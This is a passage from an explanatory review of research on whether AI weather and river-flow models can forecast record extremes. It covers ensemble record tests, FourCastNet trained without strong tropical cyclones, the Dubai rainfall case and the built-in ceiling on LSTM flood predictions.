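The reference also helps to explain why HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times. HRES starts from the analysis against which it is scored, so the reference favours it most before the forecast has had time to diverge. Averaging should matter least at these lead times, because there is little uncertainty to average over.

The original finding was more robust for wind. HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records, regardless of which dataset was used to select the records or measure the errors. In 2022, it also forecast wind records about as often as they occurred. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead selected cases in which both models forecast a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5 and mixed results against the HRES analysis. HRES thus seems better at forecasting the strength of record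 winds, but it is unclear from these tests whether that is because the AI models fail to extrapolate or because they smooth out small, sharp features.

### Ensemble forecasts for 2022

An ensemble forecast avoids the averaging problem by producing dozens of possible futures instead of one. If 15 of 50 show a record, the forecast probability is 30%. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. Both October papers tested this on 2022 weather, comparing AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble, ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based runs.

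The researchers used two scores, and lower is better for both. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record is set and 0 if not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if a record is set and 0.09 if not, and researchers average these values over all places and times.

The threshold-weighted score also accounts for severity. It compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome but treats every value below the old record as equal to that record. If the old record is 40 °C and the temperature reaches 43 °C, the forecast loses points for giving too little probability to such heat. If the temperature reaches only 38 °C, the forecast loses points for any probability it gave to temperatures above 40 °C, with a larger penalty for temperatures further above 40 °C. Both scores avoid the forecaster's dilemma because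 they include the days without records and a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probabilities.

Wessel and colleagues studied forecasts of heat over land up to five days ahead, using the HRES analysis as the reference. Their AI ensembles were Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. They also included a version of the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because forecast centres rarely issue raw model output. The Brier scores and frequencies in the table are for record heat three days ahead, while the missed records cover all lead times.

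| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS | Records above every member | Forecast frequency ÷ observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% | 0.68 |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 1.39 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 1.04–1.06 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 1.03 |

On the threshold-weighted score, the AI ensembles improved on the IFS by 20% or more for records. They were also well calibrated, meaning that records occurred about as often, and by about the same margins, as forecast. The correction reduced missed records to the level of the AI ensembles, but only by making record forecasts too frequent. London broke its July record on 19 July 2022, with a temperature above all 50 IFS runs made 36 hours and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

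Van Velthoven and colleagues covered cold and wind as well. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three research models: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast). They used a coarser grid, took ERA5 as their main reference, and evaluated forecasts up to ten days ahead. The table shows each AI model's improvement over the IFS in the threshold-weighted score, with the threshold set at the old record. Negative numbers mean the AI model did worse.

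| Records | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four models | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold, all four models | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
| Wind, three models | 16% to 19% | smaller, but still positive |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | −29% | negative |

They then raised the threshold step by step beyond the old record, measuring the distance in local standard deviations of the monthly extremes. If the AI models' forecasts were capped near their training maximum, their advantage over the IFS should shrink as the threshold rose. In two-day heat forecasts, the advantage grew, reaching 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. In two-day cold forecasts, three of the four models lost part of their advantage but remained ahead. In ten-day wind forecasts, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast fell about 5% behind the IFS at the highest threshold, and WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds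 more than five times as often as they occurred.

The heat result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 combinations of place and time went two standard deviations beyond the record, and some of them may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, WeatherNext 2's full forecast distribution was 18% worse than the IFS's. WeatherNext 2 did better on the threshold-weighted score because the IFS gave far too much probability to such heat on days when it didn't occur. Even with the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from days when no record was broken. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it differs from predicting the events themselves.

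The cold records provide better evidence of extrapolation. All four AI ensembles did better than the IFS on the 203 cases that occurred two standard deviations beyond the old record. WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the penalty in these cases, from 0.74 °C to 0.38 °C.

### How far the ensemble results can be trusted

Both papers studied only 2022, apart from one test on 2020. Wessel and colleagues give a 90% interval of 23–26% for WeatherNext 2's improvement in the Brier score, but they calculated it by resampling five-day blocks from 2022, so it doesn't account for differences between years. They also ran the 2020 test, using one AI ensemble, a version of GenCast trained and started on ERA5. It clearly outperformed the IFS when judged against ERA5 but came last when judged against the HRES analysis.

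Another weakness is that Wessel and colleagues defined records against 1979–2017, although WeatherNext 2 had been trained on data through 2021. Some of their "records" were therefore below values in the model's training data for the same place. If years were independent and the climate stable, a year that beat all 39 baseline years would have a 40/44 chance, or 91%, of also beating the four omitted years. Warming makes that share smaller, since the omitted years were among the hottest. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a baseline that runs through 2021, and WeatherNext 2 still improved the threshold-weighted score for record heat by 21% two days ahead, so the earlier baseline may have inflated the first result but did not create it.

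The papers also seem to contradict each other about the IFS. In the first, the physics-based ensemble forecast only 0.68 heat records for each one observed. In the second, it forecast extreme heat records 8.3 times as often as they occurred. The reference data explain little of this difference:

- On the fine grid used by Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 has fewer heat records than the HRES analysis. Switching to ERA5 would raise the IFS ratio from 0.68 to roughly 0.86, which is still too few forecasts.
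- On the coarse grid used by Van Velthoven and colleagues, ERA5 has more heat records (5,129 against 3,514). Switching to the HRES analysis would make the over-forecasting worse, raising the ratio from 8.3 to about 11.

A larger part of the difference probably comes from what each paper counted. The ratio of 0.68 covers all records, however narrowly broken, whereas 8.3 applies only to heat two standard deviations beyond the record. Wessel and colleagues also set a separate record for each hour, so warm nights count, and the IFS under-forecast mainly at night. Van Velthoven and colleagues set one monthly record for midnight and noon (UTC) combined, which a night-time temperature will seldom reach. Both papers took their record levels from ERA5, so where the IFS is naturally warmer than ERA5, it will pass those levels too often. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that part of the AI models'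 growing advantage for extreme heat may come from this mismatch.

The reference dataset affects the ranking of the ensembles. When Wessel and colleagues scored their operational AI models against ERA5, the models' advantage over the IFS became inconsistent, and at three days ahead the IFS had the better Brier score for records. In the other paper, the three AI models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS at the threshold of the old heat record when the HRES analysis was the reference, although most did better than the IFS again at higher thresholds. An AI model learns the quirks of its training dataset along with the weather, and it scores best against that dataset.

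Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both reference datasets also use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. For WeatherGen the figures were 7% and 16%. About half of the station records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a thermometer measures one spot and a forecast covers a whole grid cell. The AI ensembles were therefore better than the physics-based one for heat in 2022, but their highest member would often have been too low as a worst-case estimate.

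### The peer-reviewed evidence

In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (November 2026), Messori, Lau and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. They concluded that AI models mostly do better than physics-based models on tropical cyclone tracks and on temperature extremes of a kind already in the training data. Physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of the strongest events. For records, they found that physics-based models "retain the advantage", but described the evidence as narrower.

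That verdict rests mainly on Zhang and colleagues and a handful of case studies. The review excluded preprints, so it left out both ensemble papers and the work on scores by Biegert and colleagues. Messori and colleagues note that almost all published tests on records used deterministic models trained on squared error, that there are few independent tests of ensembles, and that unpublished results conflict. Their conclusion fairly describes the deterministic models in the peer-reviewed literature, but it leaves out the newer evidence on ensembles.

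Case studies show mixed results. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual locations but less accurate over the whole region and period. They predicted the sharp fall in temperature after the peak better than HRES did. For a record cold front in the United States in December 2022, AI models predicted the arrival time better than physics-based models did but failed to reproduce the extreme temperature change across the front.

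Which forecast is better depends on how it is used. Messori and colleagues cite a study of the economic value of HRES and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. HRES, which predicts more of the extremes that occur, was worth more where protection is cheap compared with the loss, while AIFS, which produces fewer false alarms, was worth more where protection is expensive. A city that can open cooling centres at little cost should therefore accept more false alarms than one deciding whether to evacuate.

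All of these tests define a record locally, but the models train on data from the whole globe. A temperature that is new to London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model may be able to forecast it by drawing on similar events elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls this translocation. Forecasting local records well is therefore weaker evidence of extrapolation than forecasting a kind of event that is missing from the training data. Researchers can test for this kind of extrapolation by removing all strong tropical cyclones from the data before training.

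## An AI weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones

Deleting events from the training data lets researchers control what a model has no example of. Messori and colleagues describe an early experiment of this kind, which Scher and Messori published in 2019. It used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz proposed in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz

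With the usual constants, the point (x, y, z) moves forever without repeating its path, but stays on a butterfly-shaped set called an attractor. A neural network trained on the whole attractor reproduced it almost perfectly. When Scher and Messori removed part of the attractor from the training data, the network did very badly on that part. The same three equations hold everywhere, so a network that had learned them would also have done well on the missing part.

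In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on FourCastNet, a global weather model from Nvidia. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is too rare to appear in the record. They chose FourCastNet because its training code was public and it took much less compute to train than Pangu-Weather or GraphCast.

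### Five training sets

The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. For each global snapshot in ERA5 from 1979 to 2015, the team found the lowest sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics. In about a quarter of the snapshots, it was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the ERA5 pressure of a Category 3 storm on the five-step hurricane scale. The team deleted those snapshots, which left Category 1 and 2 storms but nothing stronger. They also made three other datasets for comparison.

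| Version | Deleted from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random 25% of snapshots, none with a strong tropical storm | About as good as Full |
| No strong storms | All snapshots with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong western Pacific storms | Such snapshots from that basin only | Every storm there strengthened, but usually less than in Full |
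| No strong North Atlantic storms | Such snapshots from that basin only | Every storm there strengthened, but less than in Full |

The random version shows whether a smaller dataset alone harms the forecasts. The team trained five networks on each dataset, each starting from different random parameters. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which the team treated as Category 5. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per version. They did this twice, starting one day before the storm crossed 988 hPa and then one day after.

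### Hurricane Lee

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours. The full and random versions forecast this rapid strengthening about a day late, and Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of their forecasts. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee began to weaken immediately and then slowly regained strength, but its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. In ERA5, its pressure fell to about 960 hPa, according to an article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues in *SIAM News*.

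The other storms showed the same pattern. When forecasts started before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the version trained without strong storms predicted the first day of strengthening with some skill, but almost no further strengthening. When they started after that point, it predicted weakening. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

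The model's ordinary performance did not reveal this failure. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. It also predicted the tracks of strong storms about as well, since large-scale winds steer a cyclone and those winds are not unusual. The spread of the forecasts gave no warning either. Forecasters often treat a wide spread within an ensemble as a sign of uncertainty, but all 255 forecasts for Lee showed it weakening at first.

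### What the comparison isolates

Sun and colleagues chose the 20 test storms because they became extreme, which could raise the forecaster's dilemma again. Averaging alone would make forecasts of such storms too weak, and can explain why even the full version's forecasts were somewhat too weak. But it can't explain why the version without strong storms did so much worse than the random version. Both were tested on the same storms, with the same architecture, training procedure and reference data, and differed only in which snapshots the team had deleted.

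Deleting the strong storms may have made the test harsher than a real gap in the record would be. FourCastNet trains on each snapshot together with the two time steps after it, so the team also had to delete the 12 hours before each crossing of 988 hPa. Suppose a storm at 990 hPa is equally likely to be at 984, 987, 990 or 993 hPa six hours later. On average, it strengthens by 1.5 hPa. Deleting the cases that end below 988 hPa leaves only 990 and 993, so the remaining storms weaken by 1.5 hPa on average. A network fitted to these data should predict that strengthening stops near the threshold, as this one did. A natural record keeps every storm that strengthened, so it has much less of this bias.

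The test also required a large extrapolation, from training storms no deeper than 988 hPa to storms below 970 hPa. Many real records break the previous one by much less. The model went a little beyond its tropical training range, to about 980 hPa, so it failed to extrapolate far enough but was not strictly limited to the lowest training value.

FourCastNet dates from 2022 and gives a single forecast for each starting state. Varying the starting state produces many forecasts, but it doesn't train the model to represent a range of outcomes. Sun and colleagues expect their finding to hold for other AI weather models, including probabilistic ones, because all of them learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. They note that other kinds of extremes, such as heatwaves, might be easier to learn from weaker examples. The experiment also did not include a physics-based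 model, so it can't show how much better one would have done.

### Similar storms in other places

The training data for the version without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa in the middle latitudes, where winter storms often get that deep. These storms did not help the model forecast tropical cyclones of similar pressure.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of tropical cyclones and mid-latitude storms. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing water vapour, and its strongest winds are close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm grows from the temperature contrast between warm and cold air masses. In the tropics, winds increase markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, whereas in the middle latitudes low pressure often comes with light winds. The network takes the whole state of the atmosphere as input, and its training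 data included the low pressures of a strong tropical cyclone but not the combinations of values that occur in one.

Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean helped the model forecast them in another. The versions that lacked strong storms in only one basin forecast strengthening for every test storm in that basin, and the forecast pressure often fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the full version. This transfer was not guaranteed, because the inputs implicitly indicate a storm's location, and the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

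Both versions still did worse than the full one, perhaps because their data contained fewer intense storms. That explanation is plausible for the western Pacific, which accounted for about 51% of the deleted snapshots, but weaker for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. Something specific to the basin may also matter. At most seven of the 20 test storms were in the North Atlantic, since 13 were in the western Pacific.

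### Wind and pressure near the centre

One might expect a model that forecasts strong cyclones well to have learned the physical law that links their winds to their pressure. Above the layer of air that rubs against the sea, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a factor that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. For a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre and 20° latitude, the pressure surface must rise by about 5 metres per kilometre outwards.

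ERA5's Category 5 storms obeyed this balance at all distances from the centre. Forecasts from the full version and the version without strong storms violated it to a similar degree within about 200 km of the centre, yet the full version still forecast the storms' central pressure fairly well. The team concluded that the missing training examples, rather than the missing balance, were the main reason for the failure. Forcing a network to obey the balance might therefore not help it forecast unseen storms.

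### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

The transfer between ocean basins is an example of translocation. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies translocation in a real forecast. The paper appeared in 2026 as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*.

Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about one and a half years' worth. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, whereas the highest value there in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

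GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast peak rainfall above 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead, and AIFS did about as well at seven to eight days. FuXi predicted the timing and location five days ahead but forecast only about 25 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so this case isn't evidence that AI models are better at such events.

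A mid-latitude cyclone caused the rain. Sun and colleagues searched the training data for similar storms between 20° and 50° north and found many with at least as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The wind and the humidity around Dubai each had precedents, but their combination carried more moisture northwards than any case in the local data. That combination had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

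To test whether GraphCast relied on these storms, the team capped rainfall from similar storms at 30 mm per 12 hours in its 2008–2017 training data, everywhere except around Dubai, and then trained it further on the altered data. The retrained model's five-day forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. The model still predicted the circulation correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 other forecasts hardly changed.

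This is good evidence that the Dubai forecast depended on what GraphCast had learned from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the altered data kept the storms, with the right winds and moisture, but paired them with too little rain. GraphCast uses the same parameters everywhere, so training on these false examples would lower the Dubai forecast even if the original model had learned a general relation between moisture and rain that holds beyond its training data. Deleting the storms and training from scratch would be a cleaner test, but the team judged it too expensive.

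Models can also underpredict extremes that have precedents in their training data. For the five wettest mid-latitude storms of 2020–2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained wetter storms. Choosing the wettest storms makes some shortfall likely, but Sun and colleagues also blame the tendency of neural networks to smooth out small-scale features. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai support this explanation. Their peak rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, so the lack of local precedents can't have been the main reason the five-day forecast was low.

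### Knowing in advance whether a precedent exists

The researchers looked for precedents to Dubai's rainfall after it had fallen, when they knew what kind of storm had caused it and could search for winter cyclones with at least 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. Someone assessing the model beforehand would have had to guess the mechanism and the amount of rain.

Checking whether each variable stays within its training range is not enough. For the version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical cyclones, a global check on pressure would have missed the gap, because the training data still included low pressures from mid-latitude storms. One has to check combinations of variables, but a single FourCastNet input contains about 20 million numbers, so there are too many combinations to check them all. Sun and colleagues note that formal definitions of what lies outside the training data are hard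 to apply with so many dimensions.

Physical similarity is a better guide, but researchers have to test whether a given model can use it. Experts could reasonably have hoped that deep mid-latitude storms would help a model forecast tropical ones, or feared that Atlantic storms would not help it forecast Pacific ones. The deletion experiments gave evidence on both points before any operational forecast depended on the answers, but only for the kinds of storm that someone thought to delete.

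Monitoring the model in use also has gaps. A monitor for unusual forecasts would have missed the failure on Hurricane Lee, because the forecasts looked ordinary. A monitor of the inputs could have raised an alarm once the storm's actual pressure fell below 988 hPa, but only if it compared the pressure with tropical data alone. A day earlier, when a warning would have been more useful, the pressure was still within the training range. A physics-based forecast run at the same time could provide a warning if it showed a much stronger storm.

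### Tests of newer models

Messori and colleagues' review of November 2026, *SIAM News* and the Dubai paper do not describe any repeat of the cyclone experiment with a newer or ensemble model. The closest parallel is *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), in which researchers withheld Hurricane Harvey and other extreme storms from a model that generates rainfall rather than forecasting it. Van Velthoven and colleagues found good results for newer ensembles, but for local records rather than events deleted from the training data.

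*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI ensembles, whose training data included strong cyclones, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 forecast location better for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. But it and the operational version of GenCast underestimated the strongest winds in the first days of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. As with GraphCast's forecasts of records, a lack of training examples can't be the whole explanation for these underestimates.

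In both AI ensembles, stronger winds tended to accompany lower pressure, as in the reference. The rank correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference. This correlation is a looser requirement than gradient-wind balance, which has to hold at each distance from the centre, so it doesn't show that the newer models are free of the fault in FourCastNet.

### Adding simulated storms to the training data

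Giving rare events more weight in training, a common remedy, can't help with events that are absent from the data. The Chicago and New York researchers propose to supply the missing events from physics-based simulations. Strong storms are rare in simulations too, so the researchers would use rare-event sampling, which runs many copies of a simulation and regularly estimates which ones are heading towards the extreme. It replaces some of the others with slightly altered copies of the promising ones. By keeping track of these replacements, researchers can still calculate how probable the resulting extremes are.

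A fast AI model can estimate which copies are promising. The extremes that the physics-based model then produces can go into the AI model's training data, which should improve its next estimates. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) describes such a method, using the climate model PlaSim and an AI emulator of it. In an April 2026 announcement carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), the team said that as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's predictions of gray swans, but gave no test results for that figure.

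Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from real storms instead. They use a weather model that lets them calculate how small changes to the starting state affect the outcome, and they adjust that state step by step towards a chosen disaster. They turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which had moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses.

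These methods would bring the extreme event inside the training range, so the AI model would no longer have to extrapolate. The forecast would then depend on whether the simulated storms are realistic, and the physics-based models that produce them also contain formulas tuned to past weather. Someone would also have to choose which extremes to simulate, so the data would still lack any disaster whose mechanism nobody had considered.

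## Flood models whose design caps the flood they can predict

Sun and colleagues had to train 25 networks to find out how far one weather model could go beyond its training data. For the most common machine-learning model of river flow, part of the answer follows from its equations, which cap the flow it can predict no matter how much rain falls. Anyone with the trained network can calculate that cap.

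### From rainfall to river flow

The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. To predict a river's flow on a given day, hydrologists typically give it the past 365 days of rainfall, temperature and other weather, plus fixed facts about the catchment (the area that drains into the river), such as its elevation and soil. The output is the day's flow divided by the catchment's area, in millimetres, which makes it directly comparable with rainfall. For a catchment of 100 km², 1 mm a day is about 1.2 cubic metres per second.

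The memory is a list of numbers called cell states. Each day, the network updates every cell state c and computes a hidden value h from it:

c(today) = f × c(yesterday) + i × g

h = o × tanh(c)

The term g carries the new information from the day's weather and lies between −1 and 1. The other three letters stand for gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the day's weather and the previous day's hidden values. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i sets how much new information enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory affects the prediction. The function tanh compresses any number into the range −1 to 1.

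Training might produce a cell state that rises as snow accumulates and drops as it melts. But the equations don't require the cell states to match physical stores of water, or the outflow to add up to the water that fell.

The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the n hidden values plus a constant b, called the bias:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

### The ceiling

Since o lies between 0 and 1 and tanh(c) between −1 and 1, every hidden value also lies between −1 and 1. The largest contribution a hidden value can make is therefore the absolute value of its weight:

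flow < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

Suppose a network has three hidden values, each between −1 and 1, with weights 10, 6 and −4, and a bias of 2. However extreme the storm, the prediction can't exceed 2 + 10 + 6 + 4 = 22 mm a day, which would require hidden values of 1, 1 and −1. The network may not come close to 22, because the hidden values don't vary independently. If heavy rain pushes all three towards 1, the prediction approaches only 2 + 10 + 6 − 4 = 14 mm a day.

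The ceiling depends on the network's weights, and therefore on the training data. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, compared one LSTM trained on 531 US catchments with 531 LSTMs trained on one catchment each. In a test period of about ten years, more than 6,000 daily flows were above the ceiling of the network trained on their own catchment, but only 10 were above the ceiling of the joint network. Data from wetter catchments had given the joint network larger weights. Yet networks were trained on a single catchment in 122 of the 150 papers they surveyed.

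### Design storms in Switzerland

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden values, on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments. Hydrologists usually score such models by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. The LSTMs had a median NSE of 0.84 in a later five-year period, compared with 0.50 for an established process-based model.

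The trained networks' predictions had an average ceiling of 73 mm a day, far below the largest flow in the training data, 183 mm, from a flood in central Switzerland in August 2005. The networks therefore couldn't reproduce floods they had been trained on, let alone larger ones. Only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01%, had flows above 73 mm. Baste and colleagues suggest that fitting these few days at the expense of ordinary ones would have done little to lower the overall training error, and that the use of squared error and noisy measurements may have contributed, but their experiments can't separate these causes.

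To see how the networks respond to extreme rain, the team used design storms, the rainfall amounts that engineers plan for. The Swiss weather service estimates them by applying extreme value theory to station records. The team picked 201 very wet days in 25 catchments and replaced the measured rain with design storms lasting one, three or five days, with return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. The highest prediction was 60 mm a day, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Even 1,000 mm a day for five days, more than the highest yearly total ever recorded in Switzerland, did not raise that maximum.

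For comparison, the team ran a hybrid of an LSTM and HBV, a simple hydrological model that represents a catchment as a set of buckets for snow, soil water and groundwater. Water that enters a bucket must stay there, evaporate or flow on, and the outflow is typically a fixed fraction of the water stored. In the hybrid, the LSTM sets parameters such as that fraction, and the buckets produce the flow. A cap on the LSTM's output therefore doesn't cap the flow, which also depends on how much water is stored. If the fraction can't exceed one half, a bucket holding 100 mm can release up to 50 mm in a day, and one holding 400 mm can release up to 200 mm.

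The table shows how much the predicted peak rose when the team replaced a one-day 50-year storm with a 300-year storm.

| Events | Rainfall | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the most runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the top three events, the ratio of the LSTM's predicted peak to the rainfall fell by about a quarter. Hydrologists expect this ratio to rise, because as a storm grows, more of the ground becomes saturated and a larger share of any further rain runs off. In catchments that produce little runoff, the LSTM's predictions stayed well below the maximum it can predict and were often higher than the hybrid's.

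Nobody has observed the floods that these storms would cause, so the experiment can show that the LSTM's response is implausible but not which prediction is closer to the truth. The hybrid's nearly proportional response comes from its buckets and may be too weak if runoff rises faster than rainfall. The storms were also somewhat artificial, because the team changed the rain but not the temperature or sunshine, and used rainfall at a single station for models trained on catchment averages. These simplifications could change the size of the predicted floods, but they can't explain why the LSTM predicted no more flow from 1,000 mm of rain a day than from 304 mm.

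### How the gates block heavy rain

One explanation for the weak response is saturation. Once a cell state c is large, tanh(c) is already close to 1 or −1, and more rain hardly changes that value. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when tanh(c) was at least 0.9 in absolute value. During one-day storms, between about 41% and 75% of the cells were saturated, and the share barely changed in heavier storms. Even 1,000 mm of rain in a day did not saturate every cell. Many cells could still have changed, but the extra rain had little effect on them.

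The update equation partly explains this. The term i × g can change a cell state by at most 1 in a day, whether 100 mm or 1,000 mm of rain falls, because i is at most 1 and g lies between −1 and 1. A cell saturates at a state of about 1.5, so an empty cell can't saturate in one day. Three-day storms did saturate more cells.

The gates reduce the effect further. The team found that in most of the one-day design storms, the input gate kept the new rain out of the memory or the forget gate discarded most of what was already there. The gates were trained on ordinary weather, so they never had to pass on the difference between a very large storm and a larger one.

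A larger network and more data raised both the ceiling and the highest flow that the network actually predicted for the design storms (all flows in mm a day):

| Hidden values | Training data | Ceiling | Highest prediction | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |

The highest prediction rose less than the ceiling and remained far below the largest flow in training, and the response to heavier rain kept flattening. Adding hidden values also doesn't automatically raise the ceiling. Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025) explain in *The relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM and network size* that it would if the weights were random, because each new weight would add to the sum, but training adjusts all the weights together.

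Other remedies worked less well. When Baste and colleagues added a penalty for the largest error, the ceiling rose to 101 mm, but the highest predictions did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell to 0.75. Replacing tanh with a function with no upper limit made training unstable. A newer type of LSTM with exponential gates had an even lower ceiling, 66 mm.

### Tests on withheld floods

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion in an earlier study, *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They withheld real floods from training, much as Sun and colleagues later withheld strong cyclones. For each of 498 US catchments, they trained only on years in which the highest flow had a return period of five years or less, and tested on years with larger floods.

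They compared an ordinary LSTM with a version that conserves mass, so all the rain must either stay in storage or leave through an outflow the model tracks. They also included the Sacramento model, a conceptual model built from water stores, and the US National Water Model, which simulates the physical processes in more detail. The table gives median results for the years with withheld floods. The last column shows how far the predictions fell short in the highest 2% of flows.

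| Model | NSE | Bias in the highest flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |
| Sacramento | 0.66 | −31% |

The ordinary LSTM also had the smallest average error on yearly peaks, except for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years. The National Water Model was slightly better on those, but it had the advantage of being calibrated on data that included large floods. Frame and colleagues concluded that the common worry about data-driven models in extreme events was incorrect. Several of them had pioneered LSTMs in hydrology and had written the code for both versions, so they were not neutral testers. Four of the team later wrote the 2024 paper that describes the ceiling.

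The result for the mass-conserving version surprised Frame and colleagues, who had expected conservation to help because an ordinary LSTM can lose excess water. The mass-conserving version also has no fixed ceiling, since its output is a share of the actual water in its stores, which grows with the rain. Removing the ceiling was therefore not enough to improve the predictions. Frame and colleagues point out that a constraint can only reduce the set of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it makes a good function easier to find.

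Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, suggest another way conserving mass can make a model underpredict floods. Rainfall data often understate the heaviest storms. During two of the largest floods in their data, both in Oregon, more water flowed out of the catchment than was recorded as rain. Melting snow may have supplied the rest, but if the rainfall figures were too low, a model that conserves mass couldn't match the flood. An ordinary LSTM can learn to correct for such errors.

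Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the withholding test on 531 US catchments with an LSTM, HBV alone, and the same type of hybrid that Baste and colleagues used. The LSTM had the best median NSE (0.75, against 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV). In the most extreme cases, the hybrid had slightly smaller errors and predicted higher peaks than the LSTM. For floods rarer than once in 25 years, however, the difference between the two was smaller than the variation from retraining the same model with different random starting values. For floods rarer than once in 100 years, all three models had typical errors close to 60%.

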